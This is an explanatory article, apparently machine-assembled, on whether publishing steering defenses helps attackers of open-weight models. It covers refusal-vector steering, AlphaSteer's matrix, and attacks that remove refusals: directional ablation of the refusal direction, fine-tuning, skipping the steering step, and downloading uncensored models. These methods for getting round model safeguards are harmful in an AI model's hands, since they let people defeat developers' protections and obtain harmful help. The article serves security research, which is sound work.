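# Does Publishing Steering Defenses Help Attackers of Open-Weight Models?

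## What are steering defenses, and what gets published with them?

Steering defenses make a language model refuse harmful requests by changing the numbers it computes internally, instead of filtering the text that goes in or comes out. Representation-level defense is a broader term for any safeguard that reads or changes those numbers, either while the model runs or through training. Researchers develop such defenses largely on open-weight models, whose parameters (weights) anyone can download, run and alter. They usually publish the method, and often the code and data.

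Those details might also help people who want the model to answer harmful requests. How much they help depends on what such a person already has, and someone who has downloaded an open-weight model has a lot. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out that users can remove the safeguards from such a model, and that a developer can open a closed model later but cannot undo an open release.

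### How adding a vector changes what a model writes

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and writes by predicting one token at a time. Most current models are transformers, which process text through a series of layers. An activation is the vector of numbers that the model computes for one token at one layer.

The layers pass information through a running vector called the residual stream, which *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes in detail. Each layer reads from the stream, computes a result and adds it back. The stream at any depth is therefore the sum of the token's starting vector and everything the earlier layers have added. A layer's addition stays in the stream unless a later layer removes it. The stream has hundreds of dimensions in small models and tens of thousands in large ones.

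This means that a programmer can add something too, and the later layers will process it along with the rest. In symbols,

h′ = h + λv

where h is the original activation, v is a fixed steering vector and λ sets the strength of the push. The weights stay as they were. A common way to find v, according to *Activation-Conditioned Self-Distillation* (2026), is to average the activations over two contrasting groups of examples and take the difference.

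Two examples can be enough to build a steering vector. In *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) ran a model on the words "Love" and "Hate" and subtracted one set of activations from the other. Given the opening "I hate you because", the model continued with an insult, but with the vector added, it called the other person beautiful. They also built a vector for the topic of weddings. At its most effective, it brought wedding words into more than 90% of the texts from GPT-2-XL, an older OpenAI model, compared with about 2% without it. Neither vector required any training. Adding a vector too strongly makes the text incoherent, and adding it too weakly may have no effect.

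Refusal can be steered in the same way. A model's activations differ between prompts it refuses and prompts it answers along a direction called the refusal direction, and pushing the activations along it makes the model refuse.

### Defenses added at run time and defenses trained into the weights

The simplest steering defense adds a refusal vector to the model's activations on every prompt. This blocks harmful answers, but also many harmless ones. In *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*, Lee, Padhi and colleagues (2024) show a small model steered this way refusing to name two countries that use the euro.

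Their remedy is to add the vector only when a prompt looks harmful. They compute a second vector, the condition vector, from contrasting sets of harmful and harmless prompts. While the model runs, their program calculates a similarity score s between the current activation and the condition vector, and compares it with a threshold θ:

h′ = h + f(s)·λv, where f(s) = 1 if s > θ, and 0 otherwise

In some layers the comparison is reversed. The part that computes s and checks it against θ is an activation detector, which an operator could also use alone to block or flag a request. *AlphaSteer* (Sheng, Shen and colleagues, 2025) replaces the threshold with a steering matrix that computes the added vector from the current activation, so the push depends on the prompt.

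The program that runs the model applies vectors, matrices and detectors of this sort as extra steps, so they protect only while the program includes them. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) write in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that anyone with the model can trivially disable safeguards outside it. Their example is the filter on inputs and outputs, but a steering step in a separate file is also outside the model.

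Other developers train the defense into the weights. The best-known example is the circuit breaker, which trains a model so that activations leading to harmful output diverge from those in the original model. Anyone who downloads the model gets the defense with it, and an attacker has to alter the weights or interfere with the activations to defeat it, rather than just delete a line of code. Casper and colleagues still expect enough fine-tuning (further training on new examples) to undo any model's safeguards, and think the practical goal is to make that difficult.

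These two families overlap a little. Turner and colleagues liken a steering vector to a bias term, a constant that a layer adds to its output. A maker could therefore ship a fixed vector in the model's weights file. A detector and its threshold would be harder to include this way, because an on-off rule is not a constant.

### What the makers can publish

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani et al., 2024) observes that model, data and code are separate assets, and a developer can decide who may have each one and for what purpose. Steering defenses need a finer division. The table lists what a maker might publish, from least to most, and its last column gives the work that publication saves a reader who has the model.

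| Item | What it contains | What the reader would otherwise have to do |
|---|---|---|
| Description of the method | The idea and the equations | Work out what kind of defense the makers used |
| Code | A program that builds or applies the defense | Write one from the description |
| Training prompts | The harmful and harmless examples behind the defense | Collect or generate similar ones |
| Vector or matrix | Finished numbers that fit one particular model | Compute an approximation from similar prompts |
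| Detection thresholds | The scores at which a detector acts | Estimate them by trial |
| Defended model | The full weights, with the defense in place | Apply the defense to the original |
| Undefended original | The weights from before the defense | Undo the defense |

Lee and colleagues published much of what is on this list. Their paper gives the equations, describes the contrasting prompts and explains how they search for a threshold, and they released a toolkit with demonstration data. They report that most of their experiments take less than an hour to repeat, and that the threshold search takes up most of that time. A ready-made vector therefore saves very little time for a reader who has the toolkit and the same model.

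The order reflects how much of the finished system a reader receives, which may not match how much damage could follow. In much of this research, publishing the undefended original would give attackers nothing new, because it was public before the defense existed. Lee and colleagues worked with ready-made models such as Llama 2 and Qwen 1.5, and an attacker who wants one of those without the steering can download it. Withholding the original weights keeps them from attackers only if the developer built in the defense before the first release.

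### Three attackers

An attacker who runs an open-weight model on their own hardware has white-box access, which means they can read and change its weights and activations. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) also includes the ability to compute gradients, which show how a small change in the input or the weights would change the output. Nobody monitors the attacker or can cut off their access.

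Many people use open-weight models through a hosting company or a product rather than running the models themselves. An attacker who sends prompts to a hosted copy cannot read or change its activations, and may not know what the operator has added to it. But the underlying model is public, so the attacker can download and study their own copy.

With a closed model, an attacker can only send prompts and read replies. Some services also return the probabilities of possible next tokens, which Nasr and colleagues treat as a separate, higher level of access. The operator of a closed model can also change it after release. Casper and colleagues cite a GPT-4o update that OpenAI reversed in 2025 after outside testers found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI cannot do this with its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which had over 3 million monthly downloads when Casper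 and colleagues wrote.

Suppose a company runs a chat service on an open-weight model and adds a detector that triggers a refusal when a prompt resembles a request for weapons advice. The company then publishes a file containing the detector's condition vector and threshold.

- A person who runs the public model at home gains next to nothing, because their copy never had the detector.
- A person who prompts the company's service may gain a good deal. They can load the file alongside their own copy of the model and find out what the detector misses, and the company never sees the failed attempts.
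- A person who prompts an unrelated closed model gets numbers that mean almost nothing there. Elhage and colleagues note that one could rotate a model's entire residual stream, along with the matrices that interact with it, and leave its behavior unchanged. The coordinates of a vector from one model therefore have no fixed meaning in another. The general idea might still carry over, but for that the description of the method would do.

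### Adaptive attacks and the scoring of success

An attack is adaptive when the attacker designs it with knowledge of the defense. The usual definition comes from research on image classifiers, where *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) reserves the term for attacks constructed after the defense is fully specified. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), Carlini, Athalye and colleagues consider tests without such attacks to be of very little use. Results from Nasr and colleagues support this view. They attacked 12 published defenses, most of which had originally been reported to keep attack success near zero, and got past most of them more than 90% of the time.

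That gap doesn't measure how much disclosure helps attackers, because Nasr and colleagues had other advantages besides knowing how each defense worked. They also used stronger search methods and far more computing power than many of the original tests had. They say they wanted to learn whether a defense holds, not how hard it is to break. A test of what the knowledge contributed would keep the search methods and computing power constant and vary only what the attacker knows.

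The attack success rate is the share of harmful requests that a model answers under attack, as scored by a stated judge. The rate can depend on whether that judge is a list of keywords, a trained classifier or another language model. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, tested an attack that translates requests into languages with little training data. It succeeded 96.0% of the time according to a keyword judge, which looks only for the absence of refusal phrases, but 2.7% of the time according to a language-model judge that also considered how specific and convincing the answers were. The researchers read 50 selected responses from one of the models and found that 31 merely translated the request back into English.

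Changing the judge can reverse a ranking. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) describes a case in which a rule-based judge scored the same attack at 24% on Claude Haiku and 40% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while a ChatGPT judge gave 64% and 36%. In *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026), three language-model judges identified only 6% to 65% of the responses that people had marked as harmful.

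Success rates also depend on the number of attempts. Nguyen and colleagues calculate that if each try has a 1% chance of working, 90 independent tries give about a 60% chance that at least one does. Comparisons between papers are therefore unreliable, much more so than comparisons within one experiment that uses the same judge and number of tries.

### Kerckhoffs's principle and the marginal effect of disclosure

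Kerckhoffs's principle is a rule in security engineering that a system should stay secure when the enemy knows everything about it except the key. In *Kerckhoffs' Principle*, Petitcolas (2023) traces the rule to an 1883 article on military cryptography by the Dutch linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs, and draws the wider lesson that secrets should be few and easy to replace.

Carlini and colleagues apply the rule to machine learning. They let a defender keep a small secret, provided it is easy to replace and an attacker cannot extract it by querying the system. Their example of a bad secret is a fixed random vector added to a network's output, because an attacker can recover it by subtracting the expected output from the actual one.

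A steering defense has no obvious equivalent of a cryptographic key. People who run the defended model themselves need every number the defense uses, so its maker cannot keep any of them secret. A hosted service could treat its vector or threshold as a key, as long as the operator can replace it and users cannot infer it from the replies. Researchers disagree about how much makers should rely on this kind of secrecy.

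The principle helps makers decide what to design for, but it does not measure what a given publication changes. Marginal risk, an idea from the debate over open models, is more useful for that. Kapoor and colleagues use it to ask how far open models raise the risk of misuse beyond what closed models or older technology such as web search already allow. The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines the term in much the same way, as an increase over the risk that already exists.

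By the same reasoning, the marginal effect of disclosing a defense is what a published item lets an attacker do that they could not do with similar effort from the weights alone. For an attacker who cannot obtain the weights, the baseline is what prompts alone achieve. The comparison holds effort fixed because an attacker with enough time could rebuild many of the items in the table. The best evidence would come from giving the same attacker the same budget, with and without the item, and having one judge score both runs. A high attack success rate does not show that the item helped, since the attacker might have reached the same rate with the weights alone.

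## What can an attacker with the weights do without any published defense?

An attacker who has downloaded an open-weight chat model can usually remove most of its refusals cheaply, without knowing how the developer trained it to refuse. Any help from a published defense adds to what the attacker can already do.

The best-known method comes from Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. They studied 13 open-weight chat models from the Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama 2 and Llama 3 families, with 1.8 billion to 72 billion parameters. In each model, they found that removing a single direction from the activations made the model answer harmful requests, and adding it made the model refuse harmless ones.

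### How to find and remove the refusal direction

Arditi and colleagues ran each model on a few hundred instructions, half of them harmful and half harmless, and recorded the activations. They then took the difference between the two averages and scaled it to length 1:

d = μ(harmful) − μ(harmless), r = d / |d|

Here μ is the mean activation over a group of prompts, and r is the refusal direction. The same method produces many steering vectors. It gives a different candidate for each layer and token position, so the researchers tested the candidates on separate instructions and kept the one that best switched refusal off and on while changing little else.

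Directional ablation removes the part of an activation that lies along r:

h′ = h − r(r·h)

The dot product r·h measures how far the activation h extends along r. Multiplying it by r gives that part of h as a vector, which the formula subtracts. Unlike adding a fixed steering vector, ablation changes each activation by an amount that depends on h.

Suppose activations had only two dimensions, with a mean of (5, 5) for harmful prompts and (2, 1) for harmless ones. The difference is (3, 4), and dividing it by its length, 5, gives r = (0.6, 0.8).

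- For the harmful mean, r·h = 0.6 × 5 + 0.8 × 5 = 7. Subtracting 7r = (4.2, 5.6) leaves (0.8, −0.6).
- For the harmless mean, r·h = 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2. Subtracting 2r = (1.2, 1.6) also leaves (0.8, −0.6).

The two averages are now the same. Individual prompts can still differ in directions perpendicular to r, and a real model has thousands of these. This is why a model can lose its refusals and keep most of its other abilities.

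The residual stream is the sum of what the model's parts write into it, so removing the r component from all the weights that write to the stream has the same effect as erasing it from the activations. The result is an ordinary weights file that anyone can run without special software. People call this use of ablation "abliteration", and they now also use automated tools for it to test defenses.

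The algebra has a consequence for the simplest steering defense, which adds λr to every activation. If the attacker ablates r afterwards, the result is

(h + λr) − r(r·(h + λr)) = h − r(r·h)

because r·r = 1. The defender's push disappears along with the model's own refusal signal, whatever the value of λ. An attacker who has computed r from their own prompts therefore needs neither the defender's vector nor its strength. If the defender's vector points partly in some other direction, that part survives.

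### What Arditi and colleagues measured

The first test used 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, a public collection. The unmodified models refused nearly all of them. After the researchers ablated the direction, a keyword judge found far fewer refusals, and a model trained to detect harmful content classed many of the answers as unsafe. The researchers also added the direction while the models read 100 harmless instructions. One model then refused to list the benefits of yoga, saying that yoga can be dangerous.

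They compared the edited weights with other attacks on 159 requests from HarmBench, which scores responses with its own trained classifier. The table gives attack success rates for six models. A system prompt is standing instructions that come before the user's message.

| Model | No attack, default system prompt | Edited weights, default system prompt | Edited weights, no system prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
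| Llama 2 7B | 0.0% | 22.6% | 79.9% |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.5% | 6.9% | 61.0% |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.0% | 4.4% | 62.9% |
| Qwen 7B | 7.0% | 79.2% | 74.8% |
| Qwen 14B | 9.5% | 84.3% | 74.8% |
| Qwen 72B | 8.5% | 78.0% | 79.2% |

The last column describes this attacker better than the middle one, where Llama 2 looks fairly robust, because someone who runs the model at home can leave out the system prompt. On the two smaller Qwen models, the single edit did about as well as GCG, an attack that searches for a separate string of text to append to each request.

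The edit did little damage elsewhere. Llama 3 70B went from 79.9 to 79.8 on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, and from 91.2 to 90.8 on GSM8K, a set of arithmetic word problems. Scores on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods, fell more consistently, with Llama 3 70B dropping from 61.8 to 59.5. Arditi and colleagues point out that many TruthfulQA questions concern misinformation and stereotypes, which are close to the topics models refuse.

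"Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction" puts the computing cost of its attack at under $5 for a 70-billion-parameter model. The attack requires no training and no examples of harmful answers. The paper calls its work an existence proof and says its way of extracting the direction that the attack removes is probably not the best one. It also allows that this direction might stand for "harm" or "danger" rather than refusal.

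### Is there really only one direction?

Later research found more than one refusal direction. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) searched for directions with gradient descent instead of averaging. They looked for directions that make the model refuse when added, and that make it answer harmful requests when removed, without changing its replies to harmless prompts. Removing the directions they found lowered TruthfulQA scores about 40% less, on average, than removing the direction computed by averaging.

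They then searched for whole regions of such directions, which they call concept cones. A cone contains every direction of the form

r = λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λₙbₙ, with every λ at least 0 and not all of them 0

where the b's are perpendicular basis vectors. They found cones of up to five dimensions in all the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 models they tested. The larger cones contained more directions that worked poorly, especially in small models.

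A cone could still reflect a single mechanism. Even perpendicular directions may not be independent, because ablating one in an early layer can weaken another in a later layer. Wollschläger and colleagues therefore required that ablating either direction leave the other's presence in the activations unchanged at every layer. Several refusal directions met this requirement. In Gemma 2 2B, the success rate rose with each additional direction ablated, and with four or more it exceeded the rate for the single averaged direction. Further gains were small.

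For an attacker, this modestly improves a method that already works well. It matters more to developers who want to train a model to withstand ablation, because protecting one direction may leave others vulnerable.

*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) sorts refusals into 11 categories. They include safety refusals, such as those for hate speech or help with crimes, and refusals unrelated to safety, such as those for questions too incomplete to answer or requests that assume the model has a body. In Gemma 2 9B, each category had its own direction, and the cosine similarity between two of these directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 means identical and 0 means perpendicular.

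Adding any of these directions had nearly the same effect. Refusals of bad and good requests rose together, and the refusals differed mostly in style, from moral disapproval to terse confusion. The effects of removing the directions varied more. On Qwen 7B, removing a direction from a single category reversed between 0.9% and 73.5% of the refusals in a pooled test, and on Gemma 2 9B it never reversed more than 14.1%. Removing one direction computed from a mixture of all the categories reversed 87.1% on Qwen, 81.1% on Gemma and 69.5% on Llama 3 8B.

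The low figures for single categories look like bad news for the attacker, but I would not make much of them. — 

They come from a pool that includes refusals unrelated to safety, and someone who wants harmful answers doesn't need to stop a model from asking for missing details. The mixed direction also shows that the categories share a large component, which one ablation can remove.

A model encodes some information about harm outside the refusal direction. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) found that activations at the last token of the user's instruction clustered by whether the prompt was harmful, while activations at the last token of the formatting after the instruction clustered by whether the model went on to refuse.

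To separate the two signals, Zhao and colleagues followed harmless instructions with a question about whether the request could cause harm. Pushing the activations along the harmfulness direction changed the model's answer from no to yes, while pushing them along the refusal direction generally left it at no. Fine-tuning the model to accept harmful requests also left the harmfulness signal largely unchanged. In a discussion with a reader, Zhao and colleagues suggested that the refusal direction may act quite shallowly, by producing the words of a refusal.

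A company that hosts a model could use the surviving signal as a detector, but someone running the model at home can ignore it.

### A test on a 320-billion-parameter model

The models in these studies are small or old by current standards. Shi, Chen and Shen (2026), in *How Fragile Is Safety Alignment at Frontier Scale?*, tried ablation on GLM-5.3-Flash, a mixture-of-experts model with about 320 billion parameters, in which each token passes through only a few of many specialized subnetworks. The paper comes from a company, Continuum AI, and its authors have a practical interest in the result because they want models that will discuss malware and phishing for security work.

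The researchers divided the weights that write to the residual stream into three groups. Ablating the direction from any one group lowered the refusal rate by at most 0.148. Ablating it from all three lowered the rate by 0.776, from 0.949 to 0.173, on 256 harmful prompts not used to find the direction. Removing a random perpendicular direction had almost no effect. Across seven sets of harmful requests, the saved version of the edited model refused 41 to 89 percentage points less often than the original, and they detected no loss on four tests of ability.

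On one set of requests, the edited model still refused 62% of those about violence, 50% about sexual content and 48% about hate and harassment, compared with 15% about illegal goods. Each category had only 22 to 27 prompts. Shi and colleagues then computed up to 12 directions from the resistant categories alone, but removing them still left between 20% and 47% of refusals in those categories. Nobody knows why these refusals persist. The edited model also refused few requests in some areas where misuse could be serious. On another set, it refused none of 31 requests about cybercrime and 3 of 19 about chemical and biological harm.

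A commonly shared version of the attack lowered the refusal rate by only 0.066, because it misses most of the relevant weights in this kind of model. The obstacle was the model's architecture, which an attacker can inspect, not a secret defense. Shi and colleagues needed eight data-center GPUs and a few hundred prompts for their attack. They withheld their code and the direction, but acknowledge that the engineering details they published make the attack easier to reproduce.

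Ablation can also fail on smaller models. *A Granular Study of Safety Pretraining under Model Abliteration* (Agnihotri, Jakubassa et al., 2025) applied one fixed procedure to ten models and counted refusals of 50 harmful prompts before and after. Llama 3.3 and GLM-4 lost many of their refusals, but Qwen3 lost none. Among versions of a 1.7-billion-parameter model, safety training that relied on a single ingredient was easy to undo. The version that combined filtered data, rewritten harmful text, warning tags and examples of refusals kept refusing most harmful prompts. The researchers think this is because its safety training spread the relevant signals over more of the activation space. An attacker whose first procedure fails can still try another, or use a method that doesn't depend on finding directions.

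### Fine-tuning without knowing the defense

The attacker's obvious option is to fine-tune the model on harmful requests paired with answers. Gradient descent changes the weights to make such answers more likely, so the attacker doesn't need to know where the model encodes refusal or what the developer did to protect it.

Before anyone described the refusal direction, attackers could already remove a model's safety training by fine-tuning it with little data and computing power. Shi and colleagues cite earlier research in which ten examples were enough to do this to one hosted model. On open weights, 100 examples and an hour of GPU time were enough. Another team spent less than $200 to reduce the refusal rate of a 70-billion-parameter chat model to about 1%. Fine-tuning takes more computing power than ablation and requires harmful answers to train on, though not many.

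Newer models are still vulnerable. A team led by the University of Waterloo and the research group FAR.AI tested 21 popular open-weight models and was able to modify every one to bypass its safeguards, according to the university's *Major security weaknesses found in leading open AI models*.

This evidence does not show that fine-tuning defeats every defense equally easily. A defense trained into the weights might take more examples or computing time to remove, and knowing how it works might then save the attacker some of that effort. But the attacker can start fine-tuning without knowing anything about the defense.

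### Modified models that anyone can download

Most people who want a model without refusals do not need to do any of this themselves. In *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, an audit published in *Future Internet*, Sokhansanj (2025) searched the model-sharing site Hugging Face for signs that someone had weakened a model's safety training. The search found 8,608 repositories up to September 9, 2025, with about 43 million downloads in total.

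The number of distinct modified models is certainly smaller. The search terms included "roleplay", which does not always mean that anyone removed safeguards. Many repositories are also repackaged copies of the same model, often compressed to run on home computers, and a single account hosted 1,593 of them. The number of downloads may also exceed the number of users, since one user may download a model repeatedly.

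Sokhansanj's behavioral test is more informative. He gave 50 unsafe prompts to 20 modified models and five unmodified ones, with GPT-5 as judge. The modified models complied fully or partly with 80.0% of the prompts on average, and the unmodified ones with 19.2%. In a sample of 300 responses, GPT-5's judgments about compliance matched his own 99.7% of the time. Larger modified models were not consistently more compliant than smaller ones. The test shows that modified models that comply with unsafe prompts are easy to find. It does not show how well any one method works, because the 20 models were not a random sample and their makers had used fine-tuning, ablation, merging of several models, or some combination.

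Hugging Face listed over 6,000 abliterated models in May 2026, up from about 600 in 2024, according to Michigan Public's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026).

Arditi and colleagues wrote that their attack marginally lowered the bar for removing a model's safeguards but did not substantially change the risk of releasing weights, because fine-tuning could already remove the safeguards. The growth in modified models complicates that judgment. They were right about what attackers could do, but a cheaper and simpler method can lead more people to do it. The number of modified models rose fastest in the second half of 2024, just after the paper came out. That timing is weak evidence that the paper contributed, since Sokhansanj finds that the jumps tend to follow releases of major new models, and the first wave came in 2023.

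### What the attacker has before any defense file appears

An attacker with the weights of an ordinary open-weight chat model can compute its refusal direction from a few hundred prompts, fine-tune the model if that fails, and often find a copy with the refusals already removed. A published steering vector that only strengthens refusal in such a model adds almost nothing to these options.

The danger of removing a model's refusals depends mainly on what the model can already do, because removing them adds no new capabilities. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues) measured biochemical and cyber capabilities in Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5 billion to 405 billion parameters, with and without safeguards. The difference between the two conditions grew with model size. The baseline risk can therefore rise with each stronger release, even if nobody publishes another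 defense.

A defense file could help an attacker more where easy methods stop working. For instance, it might help an attacker find what causes the hard-to-remove refusals in GLM-5.3-Flash, or save time against a model whose safety training leaves no single direction to remove. It could also help people who can only send prompts to a hosted model.

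## What does a published steering matrix reveal?

The main example of a defense that uses steering matrices is AlphaSteer, by Sheng and colleagues. Its equations imply that each matrix contains only two vectors' worth of information, a refusal direction and a detector for malicious prompts, even though a matrix is far larger than a steering vector. In Llama 3.1 8B, a steering vector has 4,096 numbers and a matrix has about 16.8 million, and a defense may use a different matrix at each of several layers. An attacker who has the weights can estimate the refusal direction without the matrix, and can avoid the detector by not loading the matrix.

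### How AlphaSteer builds the matrix

Instead of adding the same refusal vector to every prompt, AlphaSteer computes the push from the activation:

h′ = h + λΔh

Here Δ is the steering matrix and λ sets the steering strength. Sheng and colleagues want Δh to be close to zero for harmless prompts and close to a refusal vector r for malicious ones.

To find r, they run 720 malicious prompts through the model and sort them by whether the model refused or complied. The vector r is the refused group's average activation minus the complied group's. Arditi and colleagues compared harmful prompts with harmless ones, so their direction may differ somewhat from r.

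To protect harmless prompts, Sheng and colleagues collect activations from about 14,000 of them and use these as the columns of a matrix B. They need a steering matrix Δ for which ΔB = 0, which means that every row of Δ must be perpendicular to every column of B. The vectors perpendicular to all these columns form the null space of B. A projection matrix P keeps the part of any vector that lies in the null space and discards the rest, so PB = 0. If Δ = DP, then ΔB = DPB = 0 for any matrix D.

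P comes from the eigenvectors of BBᵀ, a square matrix with the same null space as B. The eigenvectors with eigenvalue zero are perpendicular to every harmless activation. If the columns of U are these zero-eigenvalue eigenvectors, each of length 1, then P = UUᵀ.

In practice, Sheng and colleagues treat the smallest 60% of the eigenvalues as zero, so the protection is only approximate. When they raised this cutoff to 99% on Llama 3.1 8B, the model refused more jailbreaks, but its average score on ordinary tasks fell from 67.3 to 42.1. When they used 3,000 harmless prompts instead of 14,000, the share of harmless but dangerous-sounding questions that the model answered fell from 91.2% to 58%.

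That leaves D. Sheng and colleagues collect activations from 2,000 malicious prompts as the columns of a matrix M, and build a target matrix R in which every column is a copy of r. They choose D to minimize

‖DPM − R‖² + α‖DP‖²

This is small when the added vectors are close to r and the entries of the steering matrix are not too large. The constant α sets the penalty for large entries, which limits overfitting. The solution has a closed form:

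D = RMᵀP(PMMᵀP + αP)⁺

The symbol ⁺ marks the pseudoinverse, a version of the matrix inverse that exists for every matrix. Because the solution is a formula, the model needs no training. Building the matrices for Llama 3.1 8B took 90 seconds, while fine-tuning it on the same amount of data to refuse took 20 minutes.

### How well AlphaSteer works

Sheng and colleagues used seven jailbreak methods to disguise 100 harmful questions from the public AdvBench collection. GPT-4o judged whether each reply was a refusal. The defense success rate is the share of jailbreak prompts the model refused, or 100% minus the attack success rate. The utility score averages four tests: harmless questions that sound dangerous, general instructions and two sets of math problems.

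| Model | Defense success, undefended | Defense success, fixed r | Defense success, AlphaSteer | Utility, undefended | Utility, fixed r | Utility, AlphaSteer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48.00% | 100.00% | 91.93% | 67.1 | 29.1 | 67.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 20.57% | 100.00% | 97.29% | 77.6 | 19.7 | 75.9 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 24.69% | 99.37% | 98.20% | 63.8 | 2.4 | 62.4 |

The printed Llama averages for the undefended model and AlphaSteer are slightly wrong. The seven rates behind each average come to 49.4% and 92.7%, respectively, which doesn't change the conclusion. AlphaSteer's weakest result was 63% on Llama, against a jailbreak that hides the request in a code.

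The fixed vector's near-perfect rates are partly due to the judge, which could label a response only "reject" or "jailbreak". In one example, the fixed vector made Llama produce garbled text. The judge apparently counted this as a refusal, since the table reports that the vector stopped every prompt of that type.

Some of the seven jailbreaks are fixed templates, while others, such as GCG and PAIR, search for a prompt that works on a particular model. Sheng and colleagues do not say in their appendix whether they ran these searches against the defended model. If they ran them against the undefended model, the results show that AlphaSteer stops prompts designed for that model, which is easier than stopping prompts designed for the defended one.

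AlphaSteer reports one adaptive test on Llama, in which GCG had full access to the steering method for 200 search steps. The defended model refused 95.5% of the resulting prompts, compared with 79.5% for the fixed vector and 57.5% for the undefended model. Full access made little difference, since AlphaSteer had stopped 97% of GCG prompts in the main test. But this was a single attack with a short search, and Nasr and colleagues broke many defenses that had survived tests of this kind. The attacker in this test could also change only the prompt, while someone who runs the model can change much more.

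An outside test casts some doubt on the utility results. In *PatchBench*, Canesse, Le Bail and colleagues (2026) built their own versions of AlphaSteer and tested them on harmful prompts that each model was known to answer. For each prompt, they wrote harmful variants, along with harmless prompts that shared its structure or alarming words. A trained classifier, WildGuard, identified the refusals.

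On Llama 3.1 8B, AlphaSteer raised refusals of harmful prompts from 31.2% to 87.7%, but the share of similar harmless prompts that the model answered fell from 97.1% to 73.8%. The drop was nearly the same on the much larger Llama 4 Scout (109 billion parameters). Three other small models still answered more than 94% of the harmless prompts. Scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, fell by 2.5 to 10.3 percentage points across the four small models. Sheng and colleagues had not tested utility with MMLU. The two teams also trained on different prompts, so the method may preserve utility well only with careful preparation.

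### Why the matrix has rank one

The closed form simplifies because every column of R is the same vector. Let s be the sum of all the malicious activations in M. Multiplying R by Mᵀ then gives rsᵀ, a matrix in which every column is a multiple of r. Substituting this into Δ = DP gives

Δ = rwᵀ, where w = P(PMMᵀP + αP)⁺Ps

A matrix of this form has rank one: every column is a multiple of r and every row is a multiple of w. The steering step becomes

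h′ = h + λ(w·h)r

The dot product w·h is close to 0 for harmless activations and close to 1 for malicious ones, so it is the score of a linear detector. AlphaSteer multiplies a refusal vector by this score.

Canesse and colleagues note that AlphaSteer has no explicit gate. It has no on-off switch, but its detector score, w·h, does the same job by varying the strength of the steering. Some of the plots that Sheng and colleagues published show that the added vector Δh is shorter for harmless prompts than for malicious ones. Since the length of Δh is the absolute value of w·h times the length of r, these plots show how well the detector separates the two groups.

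The derivation also shows that AlphaSteer's fitted matrix is much simpler than its size suggests. Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering*, criticize AlphaSteer because its number of learnable parameters grows with the square of the activation's dimension, which makes it prone to overfitting when data are scarce. But in Llama 3.1 8B, two vectors with a total of 8,192 numbers determine all 16.8 million entries of the fitted matrix.

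### A worked example

Suppose activations have three dimensions and harmless activations use only the first two. P then keeps the third coordinate and sets the others to zero. Let the one malicious activation in the training data be (2, 1, 4), let r = (3, 0, 0), and let α = 0, which removes the penalty.

Projecting the malicious activation gives (0, 0, 4). The detector has to give this activation a score of 1, so w = (0, 0, 0.25). Multiplying r by wᵀ gives a matrix with a single nonzero entry, 3 × 0.25 = 0.75, in row 1, column 3.

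- For the harmless activation (5, 2, 0), the third coordinate is 0, so the matrix adds nothing.
- For the malicious activation (2, 1, 4), it adds 0.75 × 4 = 3 to the first coordinate, which is exactly r.
- For an activation in between, (2, 1, 2), it adds (1.5, 0, 0), half of r.
- For (2, 1, −4), it adds (−3, 0, 0), which pushes away from refusal.

With the penalty, the entry becomes 12/(16 + α), so the push on the malicious activation falls a little short of r. With thousands of training prompts, one detector has to fit them all, so some prompts score above or below 1.

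The last case in the list can occur because the formula has no threshold to keep the score from going negative. Plots of the added vector's length can't show whether the score is negative, because a length has no sign. Sheng and colleagues also plotted malicious activations as λ increased, and these shifted toward a single region, so negative scores were probably uncommon among the prompts they plotted.

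### What a reader can recover from the file

Anyone with the file can read the direction of r from any nonzero column and the direction of w from any nonzero row. In the example, the third column is (0.75, 0, 0) and the first row is (0, 0, 0.75). A file with a matrix for each steered layer also shows which layers the defense steers.

The matrix does not determine the length or sign of each vector. The pair (3, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 0.25) gives the same matrix as (1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 0.75), and reversing the signs of both vectors in either pair leaves the matrix unchanged. This hardly matters to the reader, who can run a few clearly harmful prompts and check the sign and scale of their scores.

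A reader cannot reconstruct the training prompts from the matrix, because many different sets of malicious prompts could produce the same w. A reader also cannot recover P, which describes all the directions that harmless prompts leave unused, because the matrix contains only one vector from that space. Makers who publish P, or the prompts behind it, therefore disclose more about the defense than they would by publishing the matrix alone.

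Sheng and colleagues tried a less transparent design, replacing the linear regression with a small neural network that can't be split into two vectors this way. It stopped slightly more jailbreaks on Llama, 93.4% on average, but the utility score fell from 67.3 to 56.1, which they suspect was due to overfitting. An attacker could still run the network to see what it detects.

### What the matrix adds for an attacker with the weights

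The easiest way to attack AlphaSteer, or any defense that a program applies as an extra step, is to skip that step. An attacker can do this by running the weights in another program or setting λ to zero, without knowing r, w or the training data.

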